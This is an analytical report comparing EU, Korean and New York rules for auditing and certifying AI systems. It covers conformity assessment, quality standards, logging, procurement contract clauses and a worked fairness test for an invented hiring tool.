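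| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI requirements added |

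The vendor of the benefits software is in the first row. Under *Annex VI*, it must check that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that its technical documentation meets the Act's requirements, and that its design process and its monitoring after launch match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The documentation has to include test results, but nobody outside the company needs to read them before the office starts using the software.

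So far the Commission has cited only the quality management standard, so a company selling face identification to the casino could not yet rely on harmonised standards for oversight or accuracy. If that is still true in December 2027, the company will need a notified body to assess its system. The benefits vendor may do its own assessment whether or not the standards exist.

A notified body's assessment goes further than the provider's own check. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the management system. It can also ask for further tests or run its own. For systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

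The European Union's 2026 amendment added an assessment of the quality management system to the existing procedure for regulated products. It also clarified that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. Bodies that already assess such products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

The main argument for self-assessment is that few outside assessors have experience with AI, and a long queue would hurt small companies most. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies exist. It will have trouble judging how well self-assessment works unless national authorities inspect systems that providers have declared compliant.

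Some systems will go unassessed for a while. If a company sells the first unit of a hiring system before 2 December 2027, it may generally keep selling the same model without assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

### What EN 18286 gives an auditor to look at

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the most concrete basis for an audit under the Act so far. In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC require documentation "written for an audience of auditors". Someone auditing the benefits vendor could ask for:

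- the name of the role that answers for risk management and approves the safeguards, with evidence that the people involved are competent
- the criteria for choosing suppliers, such as the firm that labelled the old fraud cases, and records of checks on their work
- a way to trace each version of the software to its documentation and to every customer who received it
- a review of each change, whether planned or not, for new risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
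- a monitoring system that runs until the last customer stops using the software and draws on feedback from affected persons
- a procedure for reporting serious incidents within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and 15 days otherwise
- records of faults and corrections, including whether the same fault exists in the vendor's other products

If a caseworker reports that the software flags everyone who has recently moved house, an auditor can trace the complaint through the vendor's files and see whether anyone dealt with it.

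The draft requires a vendor's quality management documentation to be common to all its AI systems and "not specific to a particular AI system". An auditor who reads only this documentation learns how the vendor handles complaints in general but nothing about wrong flags, which are covered in the technical documentation the draft also requires for each product. The vendor sets its own quality objectives, and its procedures define what counts as a breach, including tolerances. The auditor can check whether the vendor kept to its tolerances, but the draft gives no figure to compare them with.

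The draft also defines internal audits but has no clause that requires them. It otherwise mentions audits only in a list of information that management reviews "should" include. ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, requires internal audits at planned intervals. The final text of EN 18286 may differ from the draft on this point.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certifiers

Many companies will already have, or want, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The standard, published in December 2023, covers any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so the benefits office and the vendor could both be certified. The organisation sets its own objectives, assesses its risks and considers a list of 38 controls, such as assigning responsibilities and documenting data. It may omit a control if it explains why.

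The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17, partly because the standard lets an organisation weigh fundamental rights against its business goals when it sets objectives. CEN-CENELEC, by contrast, defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including protection of those rights. EN 18286 still reuses much of ISO/IEC 42001. It adapts the clauses on management commitment, policy and objectives, and copies one on documenting corrective action word for word. A vendor certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has therefore already done some of the paperwork, but the certificate brings no presumption of conformity.

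The certificate also covers the organisation, or the part it chose to put in scope, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the certificate beside software that nobody outside the company has tested. A careful buyer would ask for the scope statement and the list of excluded controls.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for AI to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, mainly on what auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. This should help, since an auditor who has only checked factories might accept a poor explanation of how a model was validated. But a management audit still doesn't test the product, and the company under audit still chooses and pays the certifier.

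### The Korean certificate

Korea does not require conformity assessment for high-impact AI. Article 30 of the AI Basic Act lets the ministry support verification and certification that organisations undertake voluntarily, for example by issuing guidelines, funding research and training specialists. Companies that offer high-impact AI must "endeavour" to obtain verification or certification beforehand, the same weak verb used in the article on impact assessment.

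The certificate grew out of a development guide by TTA, the Korean standards body, which was optional at first. The ministry and TTA describe the guide as reference material in *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022) and tell developers to select what suits their purpose and circumstances. TTA's English version follows the order of development, starting with planning and design, then data collection. The 2023 general edition had 67 items to verify, according to NIST (2024), which matched each with its own risk management framework. The ministry later used a list of 69 items to write the guideline for operators.

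A certifier has to check every applicant against the same items, because otherwise the same mark would mean different things. In December 2023 the ministry and TTA adopted Korea's first industry standard on trustworthy AI, which sets requirements for a system's whole life cycle. Shin & Kim trace it to the 2020 ethics standards and six sector guides from 2022 and 2023. The standard is probably the most direct route from Korea's ethics principles to something an outsider can check.

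TTA's mark, called CAT (Certification of AI Trustworthiness), nonetheless covers quite different things:

- In May 2026, TTA certified the Gyeonggi provincial government's arrangements for managing AI, with the governor as the person finally responsible. It used an international standard on organisations' use of AI, ISO/IEC 38507, as the criteria. This was the first CAT certificate for governance, Digital Today reported.
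- In July 2026, the telecoms company KT received version 2.0 of the certificate for a large language model, according to Yun (2026), who describes the scheme as private and self-regulatory.

The Gyeonggi certificate covers an organisation and is based on a review of its governance. Such a review does not involve testing the software that handles a resident's application, though a resident who sees the mark on the province's website might reasonably think that TTA has tested it. The KT certificate covers a model and is closer to a product audit, but a language model can pass reliability tests and then perform badly inside a benefits system that KT did not build.

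### What logs can prove

Certificates describe a company or a product at the time of the audit. To find out what happened to a particular claimant in March, an auditor needs logs, the records a system makes automatically while it runs. Article 12 of the AI Act says high-risk systems must be able to record events over their lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider monitor the system after launch and the deployer monitor its use.

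The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The casino's log would therefore name both reviewers for each match, but it would not have to show that one of them spent ten seconds on it.

For other systems, the provider works out what to record. The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, has separate clauses on events that point to hazardous situations, substantial modifications, problems after launch, and whatever the deployer needs to monitor. DIN's contents list for the draft also includes a table of traceability levels. The public enquiry on the draft opened on 28 May 2026 and ran for 12 weeks, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (ISS, 2026).

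VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview of the drafts, explains that providers use risk management to identify which events to log. The log can therefore miss harms that the risk file omits. If Provider A never listed groundless investigations as a harm, it has little reason to record how many people had to attend an interview needlessly.

The draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for more detail. According to VDE, routine operation, automated checks and human interventions all trigger logging under that standard's 2025 draft. Entries include time stamps, error details and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The standard sets no fixed format, so an auditor comparing two vendors may have to reconcile very different log files.

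For the benefits software, a reasonably complete log could answer some of a claimant's questions.

| The claimant's question | What the log could show | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software flag me, and when? | The flag, the time and the software version | Whether another version would have flagged her |
| Who stopped my payment? | The caseworker's user ID and the time of the decision | Whether managers had told staff to confirm flags |
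| Did anyone read my file? | How long the file was open | Whether the caseworker was reading it |
| Was the flag wrong? | Whether someone later reversed it | The truth about flags that nobody reviewed again |
| Does the software treat people like me worse? | Flags and reversals for all claimants | Which group each claimant belongs to |

Logs are strongest as evidence of how people worked. If a caseworker made 400 confirmations in an eight-hour day, each took at most 72 seconds on average, and a policy requiring careful review doesn't change that. Logs also make it easy for managers to monitor caseworkers, which is one reason the drafters included a privacy clause.

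Answering the question in the last row requires data on ethnic origin, which the office normally may not use freely. The 2026 amendment lets deployers process such data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But one condition is that no other party may receive or access the data, so an outside auditor might have to write the analysis and let the office run it, which would make the result less independent. The amendment does not require anyone to look for bias this way.

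Logs may also be deleted before someone needs them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers. The period should also suit the system's purpose, so a benefits office ought to keep its logs longer. If it kept them for only six months, a claimant who found a lawyer after eight would be too late to get them. Korea's five-year rule for operators might not help her, because the evidence operators must keep is mostly about their safeguards and may include nothing on her case.

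### New York's audit law

New York City has more experience with compulsory AI audits than Korea or the EU. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has allowed employers there to use an automated tool to help decide on hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well lose a discrimination case.

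For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look at 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and the required notices from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that uses no such tool from one that uses a tool and ignores the law. The good ratios are also hard to interpret, since an employer with bad results could drop the tool, or decide that the law did not apply, and publish nothing.

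Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors. They concluded that the law had failed to create a working audit system. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. With so few interviews, the study is better at explaining these problems than at measuring how common they are.

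In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited the city department that enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's information line to ask about such tools, staff sent three quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

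### What New York can teach Korea and the EU

The clearest warning for Korea is about self-classification, because Korean companies also classify their own AI, and they don't have to publish the result or obtain a certificate. Researchers could not repeat the New York count in Korea, because a company without a certificate has broken no rule. In the EU, a provider that considers a listed system not to be high-risk must document its reasons, which an authority can then check.

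Complaints are also a poor basis for enforcement in both places, because a job applicant or benefits claimant rarely knows that software was involved and almost never knows how it treated other people. The Comptroller's result suggests that authorities have to choose companies to inspect themselves, and need staff who can recognise a problem.

The choice of measure may matter as much as the duty to audit. New York's formula would compare the shares of honest claimants who kept their payments under Provider A's software, which were 97.0 per cent for the minority and 99.2 per cent for everyone else. The ratio is 0.98, which looks excellent. If the auditor instead compares the shares of honest claimants who lost their payments, the minority's rate is almost four times as high. Both calculations are correct, and a vendor free to choose would probably publish the 0.98 ratio. Neither the draft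 EN 18286 nor the Korean guideline for operators specifies which measure to use.

Low compliance in New York does not show that the EU's rules will fail in the same way. The city fines employers between 500 and 1,500 dollars per violation, while a provider that breaches its duties under the AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The AI Act also requires a provider to deal with the bias it finds, which the New York law does not. But New York employers have to publish their results and hire an independent auditor, and the benefits vendor has to do neither.

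None of these studies measured whether the audits made hiring fairer. That would require data on applicants and hiring decisions from before and after July 2023, ideally with employers in a comparable city as a control group. Employers have little reason to share that data.

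## How public purchasing makes principles binding

New York employers can keep their hiring data private, but the benefits office can refuse to buy software until the vendor shows how often the software wrongly flags honest claimants in each group. No statute has to require this. Once the vendor signs a contract, it must deliver what the contract describes, and the office can sue if it doesn't.

A principle with no legal force can become binding in the same way, but only if the office first turns it into a requirement that can be checked. If the contract required only that the software "support human judgment", the vendor could point to a confirm button, and a judge would have little basis for deciding whether that was enough.

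### Six points in a purchase

The table follows the benefits office through a purchase. The examples are invented.

| Point in the purchase | What the office could write | If the vendor falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Bidders must submit an impact assessment of this product | The office excludes the bid |
| Technical specification | The software cannot suspend a payment until a named caseworker has recorded a decision | The office rejects the bid |
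| Award criteria | Up to 10 points for how easily claimants can contest a flag | The bid loses points but can still win |
| Contract clause | The vendor keeps the logs until the contract ends | The vendor is in breach |
| Acceptance test | Caseworkers must reject at least 80 per cent of planted wrong flags | The office does not accept the software or pay for it |
| Remedy | The vendor repairs defects within 30 days or loses part of its fee | The office deducts the money and may end the contract |

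A low price can make up for lost points, but not for failing a technical specification. A purchasing office that cares about a safeguard should therefore make it a specification, and use points for things that vendors can do better or worse.

The office has more bargaining power before it signs, while several vendors are competing for the contract. Afterwards it depends on one vendor, switching is expensive, and EU law restricts major changes to a signed public contract. EU law also requires award criteria to relate to the subject of the purchase, so the office may score how this software treats claimants but not a vendor's general ethics policy.

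### What Korean public bodies must consider first

Article 35 of Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies only to try to assess high-impact AI, but it requires public bodies to give priority consideration to products that have an assessment. Shin & Kim's English summary of the rule, that "priority must be given" to such products, is somewhat stronger than the Korean text, which uses a verb meaning "consider". A public office that considered an assessed product and then chose a cheaper, unassessed one would probably comply.

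The draft decree, as reproduced in Korea's guideline on impact assessment, lists what an assessment must contain and lets a company do the assessment itself or hire someone else. Neither the decree nor the guideline contains a rule on scoring.

"Priority consideration" could therefore mean at least three things in a tender:

- a tie-breaker, which matters only when two bids have equal scores
- a fixed number of extra points
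- a first look, in which the office turns to products without an assessment only if no assessed product meets its needs

Looking at assessed products first seems closest to the Korean wording. But on any of these readings, the preference depends on whether an assessment exists, not on what it found. Provider A could rate its software's effect on equality as "very high" on the form and still get ahead of a competitor with safer software and no form. The office can correct for this by asking for the assessment and giving points for what the vendor changed because of it, but it has no legal duty to do so.

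### Points for being AI

Korea has gone much further with a different preference. An amendment in force since 21 July 2026 requires public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). This preference, in Article 16, already has a procedure and a score.

A company applies to an industry association, KOSA, for confirmation that its product counts as AI. The standards body TTA does the technical review, and the procedure takes at most 45 days. *AI 공공조달 문턱 낮아졌지만…"납품 후 책임까지 따져야"* (이, 2026), a report on an industry seminar, lists the advantages: a confirmed product gets 1.5 extra technical points in some qualification reviews, the government has relaxed the requirement for past deliveries in some software contracts, and one common type of framework contract now requires only two competing suppliers instead of three.

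Suppose price counts for 20 points, and the office scores each bid's price by dividing the lowest price by the bidder's own price and multiplying by 20. Under these rules, 1.5 points would make up for a price about 8 per cent above the lowest, which could easily decide a close tender.

Bang Seok-ho, who heads the AI industry centre at the law firm Lin, told the seminar that the confirmation differs completely from verification in the legal sense and does not guarantee safety or trustworthiness. It takes the place of other proof, such as a record of past deliveries. *포티투마루, 정부 공인 AI 제품·서비스로 공공 진출 탄력* (이, 2026) reports that the company 42Maru obtained the confirmation for version 1.1 of a language model and version 1.3 of a search product. A buyer on a multi-year contract will probably use later versions.

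A product can therefore earn points in Korea for being AI, although nobody has set how much an assessment of its effects on people should count. The two preferences can also conflict. Under Article 16, the benefits office has to consider AI when it plans its fraud checks, but neither preference requires it to ask whether it needs AI for them.

The Public Procurement Service, which buys for much of the Korean government, also plans to add an AI category to the review through which it designates "excellent products" (이, 2026, *조달청, AI제품 공공조달 진입로 확대*). Products with this or a similar "innovative" designation brought in 5.5 trillion won last year, 7.9 per cent of the article's 69 trillion won total for public procurement. The agency's plans for the second half of 2026 treat AI and robots as strategic industries to support, according to 이데일리's *AI·로봇 등 신산업, 공공조달이 선도한다* (2026). Supporting an industry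 is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't help the claimant unless someone adds a criterion on oversight or discrimination.

It is unclear whether any public body has yet scored a tender under Article 35. The Act has been in force for less than eleven months, and purchases take much longer. *기획부터 본사업까지 4년…낡은 조달 혁신 없인 '공공 AX' 성공없다* (최, 2026) puts the time from planning to the main project at four years in its headline. The agency publishes tender notices online, so a researcher could count how many mention an impact assessment and how many points it earns.

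### The EU's model clauses

In the EU, the buyer's main tool is a set of ready-made contract terms, based on those the city of Amsterdam had drafted for its own purchases of algorithmic systems. A first European version appeared in April 2023 and was revised after discussions with the Commission's department for industry and a group of large public buyers, according to Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses*. Jeroen Naves of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken drafted the September 2023 version. *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Naves, 2023) presents the text as a draft for discussion, not an official EU document.

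The current edition of the model clauses came out on 5 March 2025, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, and follows the final text of the AI Act. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light one for other systems that could still harm people's safety or rights. In a disclaimer to its *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the European Commission calls the clauses a working document that does not reflect its official position, and buyers use them at their own risk.

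A buyer can also apply the clauses to an algorithmic system that the AI Act does not cover, such as a simple rule that flags frequent changes of address.

### Human oversight, from the Act to the contract

The duty of human oversight reaches the benefits software in four steps:

1. Article 14 of the AI Act will bind the provider from 2 December 2027, and public authorities will enforce it.
2. Article 7 of the model clauses repeats the Act's five abilities of an overseer almost word for word. The vendor now owes them to the office, from delivery until the contract ends, even if delivery is next month.
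3. An optional paragraph refers to Annex F, which is blank. Here the office can list the controls it wants, such as a screen that shows the records behind each flag, and a practice mode with planted errors.
4. The vendor must test the system before delivery, against measures and limits set beforehand. If the office asks, the vendor must also test it in the office's own environment, which would show how it works with real caseworkers and their real workload.

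The second step alone adds little, because Article 7 is as general as the law it copies. Most of the precision has to come from the annexes, which the buyer has to write. A small office with no technical staff may well leave Annex F empty or delete it. The clauses also omit the two-person check for biometric identification, so an authority buying such a system has to rely on the Act for that check or add it to the contract.

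Like the Act, the model clauses let the vendor judge which remaining risks are acceptable, but the buyer can take over part of that decision in Annex G, which covers accuracy. The office can require there that the software wrongly flag no more than 4 per cent of honest claimants in any ethnic group. Provider A's software would stay within 4 per cent on average but exceed it for the minority. To check this, the office would need lawful access to data on ethnic origin.

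The clauses define delivery as the time when the vendor tells the buyer that the system meets all the agreed conditions and is ready for use, so the vendor decides whether its own system meets them. An office that wants to run the final test itself, and to pay only after the software passes, needs to put that in the main agreement.

### Explanation, from the Act to the contract

The benefits office has to understand the software to give claimants the explanation they can request under Article 86 of the AI Act, but the vendor may prefer to keep the details secret.

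Under Article 14 of the model clauses (not the Act's Article 14), the vendor must help the office give a "clear and meaningful explanation" at the office's first request. The vendor must also supply the information needed to show how the system produced a particular output, and the office may pass this on to the claimant as far as necessary. The clause covers the source code, the datasets, the reasons for choosing a particular model, and that model's performance.

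This is considerably more than the claimant could get under the Act alone, but the whole clause is optional. The table shows what else the buyer has to opt into.

| What the office may want | Included as standard | Only with an optional clause |
|---|---|---|
| To check the controls for overseers | Technical documentation, and a test at the office on request | Controls that the office specified in Annex F |
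| To see the logs | The vendor keeps those it controls and hands them over when the contract ends | Access in real time |
| To explain a decision | A system transparent enough for the office to interpret its output | The vendor's help, including source code and data |
| To assess the effect on rights | The vendor's risk documentation | The vendor's cooperation in the assessment |
| To inform the public | The conclusions of an audit | The documentation, for example in a public register |

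The standard rule on logs would already help a claimant who found a lawyer only after eight months.

A Korean office could borrow the clause on explanation so that the vendor's explanations reach claimants as well as the office. The contract could require the vendor to explain each suspended payment in writing, in language the claimant can follow, and the office could then send her the explanation.

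### Inspection and default

The model clauses let the buyer audit the vendor once per calendar year and again after any substantial modification. The vendor must provide information, let its staff be interviewed and open its premises. The buyer may use an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. If it finds defects, it sets a reasonable deadline for repair, and a vendor that misses the deadline is automatically in default.

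The clauses don't specify a payment for default, a deduction from the price or a right to end the contract, so those consequences have to come from the main agreement or national contract law. The vendor's duty to repair applies when it breaches obligations "under this article", which read literally means the article on audits and not the one on human oversight. The drafters probably meant all the obligations, since the audit report covers the whole agreement, but a careful buyer would change the phrase.

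Bang criticized Korean purchasing on the grounds that a one-time inspection is not enough for AI. He wanted contracts to settle who pays for data updates and who is liable if an update leads to a security breach. The EU clauses partly address this by requiring the vendor to keep the system compliant for the whole contract, correct problems immediately and repeat its conformity assessment after a substantial modification, normally without an extra fee. The vendor must also cover claims by others for breaches of data protection rights, unless the office's own data caused them.

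### Does anyone check?

Many buyers probably won't use these rights. The buyer pays the auditor and, unless the audit reveals a breach, also pays the vendor a reasonable fee for its costs. This could deter offices with tight budgets, since an audit costs them more when it finds no breach. Buyers also need staff who can understand test results. The Dutch organisations that skipped so many risk assessments may not be much better at auditing their suppliers.

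It is unclear how many public buyers have signed contracts with the EU clauses, or whether any has put a vendor in default. A contributor to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the clauses are "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private contracts too, but that is one practitioner's opinion. Useful evidence would include signed contracts with their annexes, the clauses that buyers deleted at a vendor's request, and the number of audits.

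Vendors seem most likely to refuse the clause on source code and datasets, and some could not comply with it. In a note to buyers, the Commission explains that the clause on data was written on the assumption that the vendor or its subcontractors have full access to the datasets. A vendor that builds benefits software on another company's language model usually has neither the training data nor the model's source code. The office would have to accept less, such as test results on its own cases, or choose a simpler system. The rule against extra fees may also lead vendors to raise their initial prices.

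Kim Sook-kyung, a visiting professor at the technical university KAIST, argues that most public AI projects in Korea still follow the methods used for ordinary IT projects, which handle uncertain results and constant experimentation badly (김, in *AI 사업의 본질에 맞는 새로운 사업 관리 패러다임*). This matters for acceptance tests because the benefits office may not know what rate of wrong flags is achievable when it writes its tender. It could buy a short trial first, measure the rate on old cases, and set the limit before committing to the full contract.

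A trial takes time, though, and most of the pressure is for speed. At a National Assembly debate in August 2026, participants blamed slow purchasing for holding back AI in government and called for fast tracks. 남 (2026), in *[현장] 공공 AX 확산, 관건은 '제도'…AI 특성 맞는 발주·계약 체계 갖춰야*, reports that the debate centred on how to change ordering and contract rules to fit AI. A fast track could shorten budgeting without hurting the claimant, but it might hurt them if it dropped the trial.

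Japan instead puts duties on the buyer. Its rules for how ministries buy and use generative AI date from May 2025, and the government extended them to more kinds of system in June 2026 (デジタル社会推進会議幹事会, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン*, 2026). Officials consult one check sheet when they write the specification and another for the contract, then check safety and quality regularly after launch (先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード事務局, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた論点候補*, 2025). Each ministry has a chief AI officer who oversees this work. The EU clauses, by contrast, bind vendors only when a buyer chooses to include them, and they let the buyer decide whether to carry out an audit.

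If the office never audits, the claimant can do little about it. She is not a party to the contract, so she normally cannot enforce the limit on wrong flags, even though the office wrote it to protect people like her. The office could give her the right to enforce it in the contract, or at least publish the limit and the test results so that her lawyer can use them.

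## A hiring system taken through both sets of rules

Private employers do not have to follow public purchasing rules, so a job applicant's protection depends on what the law requires of the company that made the software and the employer that uses it. Suppose a company in Seoul with 15 employees sells a hiring tool in Korea and the EU. The tool reads CVs and written answers, then scores and ranks the applicants. Recruiters read applications from the top of the list and stop when they have enough people to interview.

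In Korea the vendor counts as an AI developer. Its duties have applied since 22 January 2026, though the grace period for fines is still running. In the EU the vendor counts as a provider, and its duties for hiring systems start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's research service.

### Choices at the design stage

The vendor has to find out whether its tool falls under the rules. In *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, an article for the employment law firm Littler, Rhim writes that tools for screening CVs and ranking candidates may count as high-impact AI. There is little doubt that the vendor's tool does, because the ministry used a hiring system as its worked example of high-impact AI.

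The EU's AI Act lists hiring tools among its high-risk uses. Providers of some listed systems can argue that their product isn't high-risk because it only does minor preparatory work, but this exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people, which includes those that score applicants.

Suppose the vendor also considers adding video interviews and scoring candidates' enthusiasm from their facial expressions. This would be illegal in the EU, however accurate the scores were. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. Korea's AI Basic Act has no such ban. The vendor could build two versions, but leaving out the video would be cheaper.

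A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling there, whatever its size. Korea requires foreign companies to appoint a local representative only if they are large or have already paid a fine for ignoring an order. A company counts as large if, for example, it had revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year or more than a million Korean users a day.

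The employer's position differs more. In the EU it is a deployer with duties. In Korea, Shin & Kim (2026) would treat it as a user with no duties. On Rhim's wider reading, an employer might be covered because it deploys a tool that materially affects people's rights. The wording of the Korean Act supports Shin & Kim's reading, since an employer ranking its own applicants does not offer anyone an AI product or service. But a personnel subsidiary that runs the tool for a whole corporate group might be an operator.

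### The ministry's completed hiring record

The ministry's operator guideline includes a completed safety and trust document, 22 pages long, for an imaginary hiring system called AI-Career. This system is more ambitious than the vendor's tool. It screens CVs and cover letters, analyses video interviews and makes the final hiring decision automatically. The document covers:

- the people responsible, from the chief executive, who chairs the risk committee, to the customer service contact
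- the three models in the system, which analyse video, speech and text, with the algorithms and methods of explanation for each
- the training data, including 20,000 interview recordings (about 7,000 hours), 65 per cent of them from men and 35 per cent from women
- the steps for answering a request for an explanation, which end with an email setting out the main evidence and any follow-up
- a monthly check of results by sex, age and race
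- answers to all 65 self-check questions, every one of them "yes"

The completed form improves on the ministry's blank one because the imaginary company measures severity by infringement of people's rights and interests instead of bodily harm. It assigns the maximum severity of 5 to large-scale structural discrimination or a direct effect on decisions to reject people.

But even the most severe discrimination would total only 6, a low risk, if it had never occurred before. A company can therefore keep its score low by never comparing results for men and women, because it will then record few cases of discrimination. AI-Career's monthly check makes this less likely.

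The document is less convincing on human control. The system decides automatically who gets the job, but the company's guide for employers forbids them to use the result as the only reason for rejecting someone. The rules on when a person steps in do not resolve this:

- If the system's confidence is too low, such as 0.62 against a threshold of 0.80, it displays a warning and the score. Nobody has to review the application.
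- If it cannot find a sentence in the applicant's answers to support its result, it leaves the sentence out and sends an error message to the operator.
- If the results for one group, such as women, differ from the others by more than a set limit, staff review all results for that group and may adjust the model. The document does not give the limit.

The document also names each test and the file that records it, but the form has no field for the result, so a reader learns that the company checks for bias every month but not what it found. Some file numbers are wrong. The list of documents numbers the fairness register RM-REF-0002, but the page on testing gives it the risk register's number. The slip is trivial and the example is invented, but the company answered "yes" when asked whether its documents are consistent. An outside auditor would probably have caught the error.

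The vendor could use the same form for its own tool. It would need to describe only a text model, and it could add a column for test results because the ministry lets companies adapt the form.

### What the EU file adds

Under the AI Act, the vendor keeps technical documentation, with the contents listed in Annex IV, for its own files and for authorities. Article 13 also requires instructions for use, which go to every employer that buys the tool.

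| Subject | Korean safety and trust document | EU technical documentation | EU instructions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Size, source, cleaning and distribution | The same, plus selection and labelling | Relevant information, where appropriate |
| Design | Algorithms and system structure | Main choices, the reasons for them and the assumptions about the people affected | The tool's purpose and limits |
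| Tests | Names of tests and of the files that record them | Measures, results, and dated and signed reports | Accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups |
| Human control | When and how a person steps in | An assessment of the measures needed | The measures, and help with interpreting scores |
| After launch | Regular checks and updates | A monitoring plan | Expected lifetime, maintenance, and how to collect and read logs |
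| Who sees it | Users and the minister on request, without trade secrets | Authorities on request | Every employer that uses the tool |

For an employer, the biggest difference is access to test results. In the EU the vendor would normally have to tell employers how well the tool works for women and for men, while in Korea it could keep those results in an internal file.

The draft standard on logging and transparency, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), does not seem to add much detail. In its contents list, the clauses on technical documentation and instructions for use both start on page 19, and the annex after them starts on page 20. The vendor will mostly have to work from Annex IV itself.

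The vendor has a further problem if it built the tool on another company's language model. The model's developer may have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but signing does not create a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament's research service points out. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models. The vendor would still have to test its own tool on job applications, because the developer's tests do not show how the tool ranks warehouse managers.

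### A fairness test in numbers

Suppose the vendor tests the tool on 1,000 past applications for warehouse management jobs. All the numbers are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Shortlisted by the tool | 180 | 92 |
| Selection rate | 30 per cent | 23 per cent |

The impact ratio, as in New York, is 0.77 (23 ÷ 30), and the difference is 7 percentage points. Either could be partly chance, because another 1,000 applications would give somewhat different results. A confidence interval shows the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. To calculate a 95 per cent interval for the difference:

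1. For each group, multiply the selection rate by the share not selected and divide by the number of applicants. This gives 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 600 = 0.00035 for men and 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 400 = 0.00044 for women.
2. Add the two figures and take the square root, which is 0.028. This is the standard error.
3. Multiply it by 1.96, which gives 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

The interval runs from 1.5 to 12.5 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A similar calculation for the ratio, on a logarithmic scale, gives an interval from 0.62 to 0.95. This includes the American warning level of 0.8, so 1,000 applications are not enough to tell whether the tool's true ratio is above or below that level.

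A single employer would have far less data. If 60 men and 40 women applied and the tool shortlisted 18 men and 9 women, the ratio would be 0.75, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.50. The tool might strongly favour men or strongly favour women, and the employer could not tell. The vendor can combine results from many employers, so it should run this test. It should also check large employers separately, because a problem at one of them might not show up in the average.

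Now suppose the vendor pays experienced recruiters to read all 1,000 applications and decide who is qualified. They consider 240 of the men (40 per cent) and 120 of the women (30 per cent) qualified.

| Recruiters' judgment | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 150 of 240 (62.5 per cent) | 75 of 120 (62.5 per cent) |
| Not qualified | 30 of 360 (8.3 per cent) | 17 of 280 (6.1 per cent) |

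A qualified woman has exactly the same chance of being selected as a qualified man, so the tool has no gap in equality of opportunity. It has a 7-point gap in demographic parity, which compares selection rates for all applicants. It narrowly fails equalized odds, which also requires unqualified men and women to have equal chances.

Better engineering would not remove the conflict as long as the recruiters find a larger share of the men qualified. If qualified men had the same chance of being shortlisted as qualified women, and unqualified men the same chance as unqualified women, the overall selection rates could be equal only if the tool shortlisted unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless for screening. The vendor therefore has to choose a measure.

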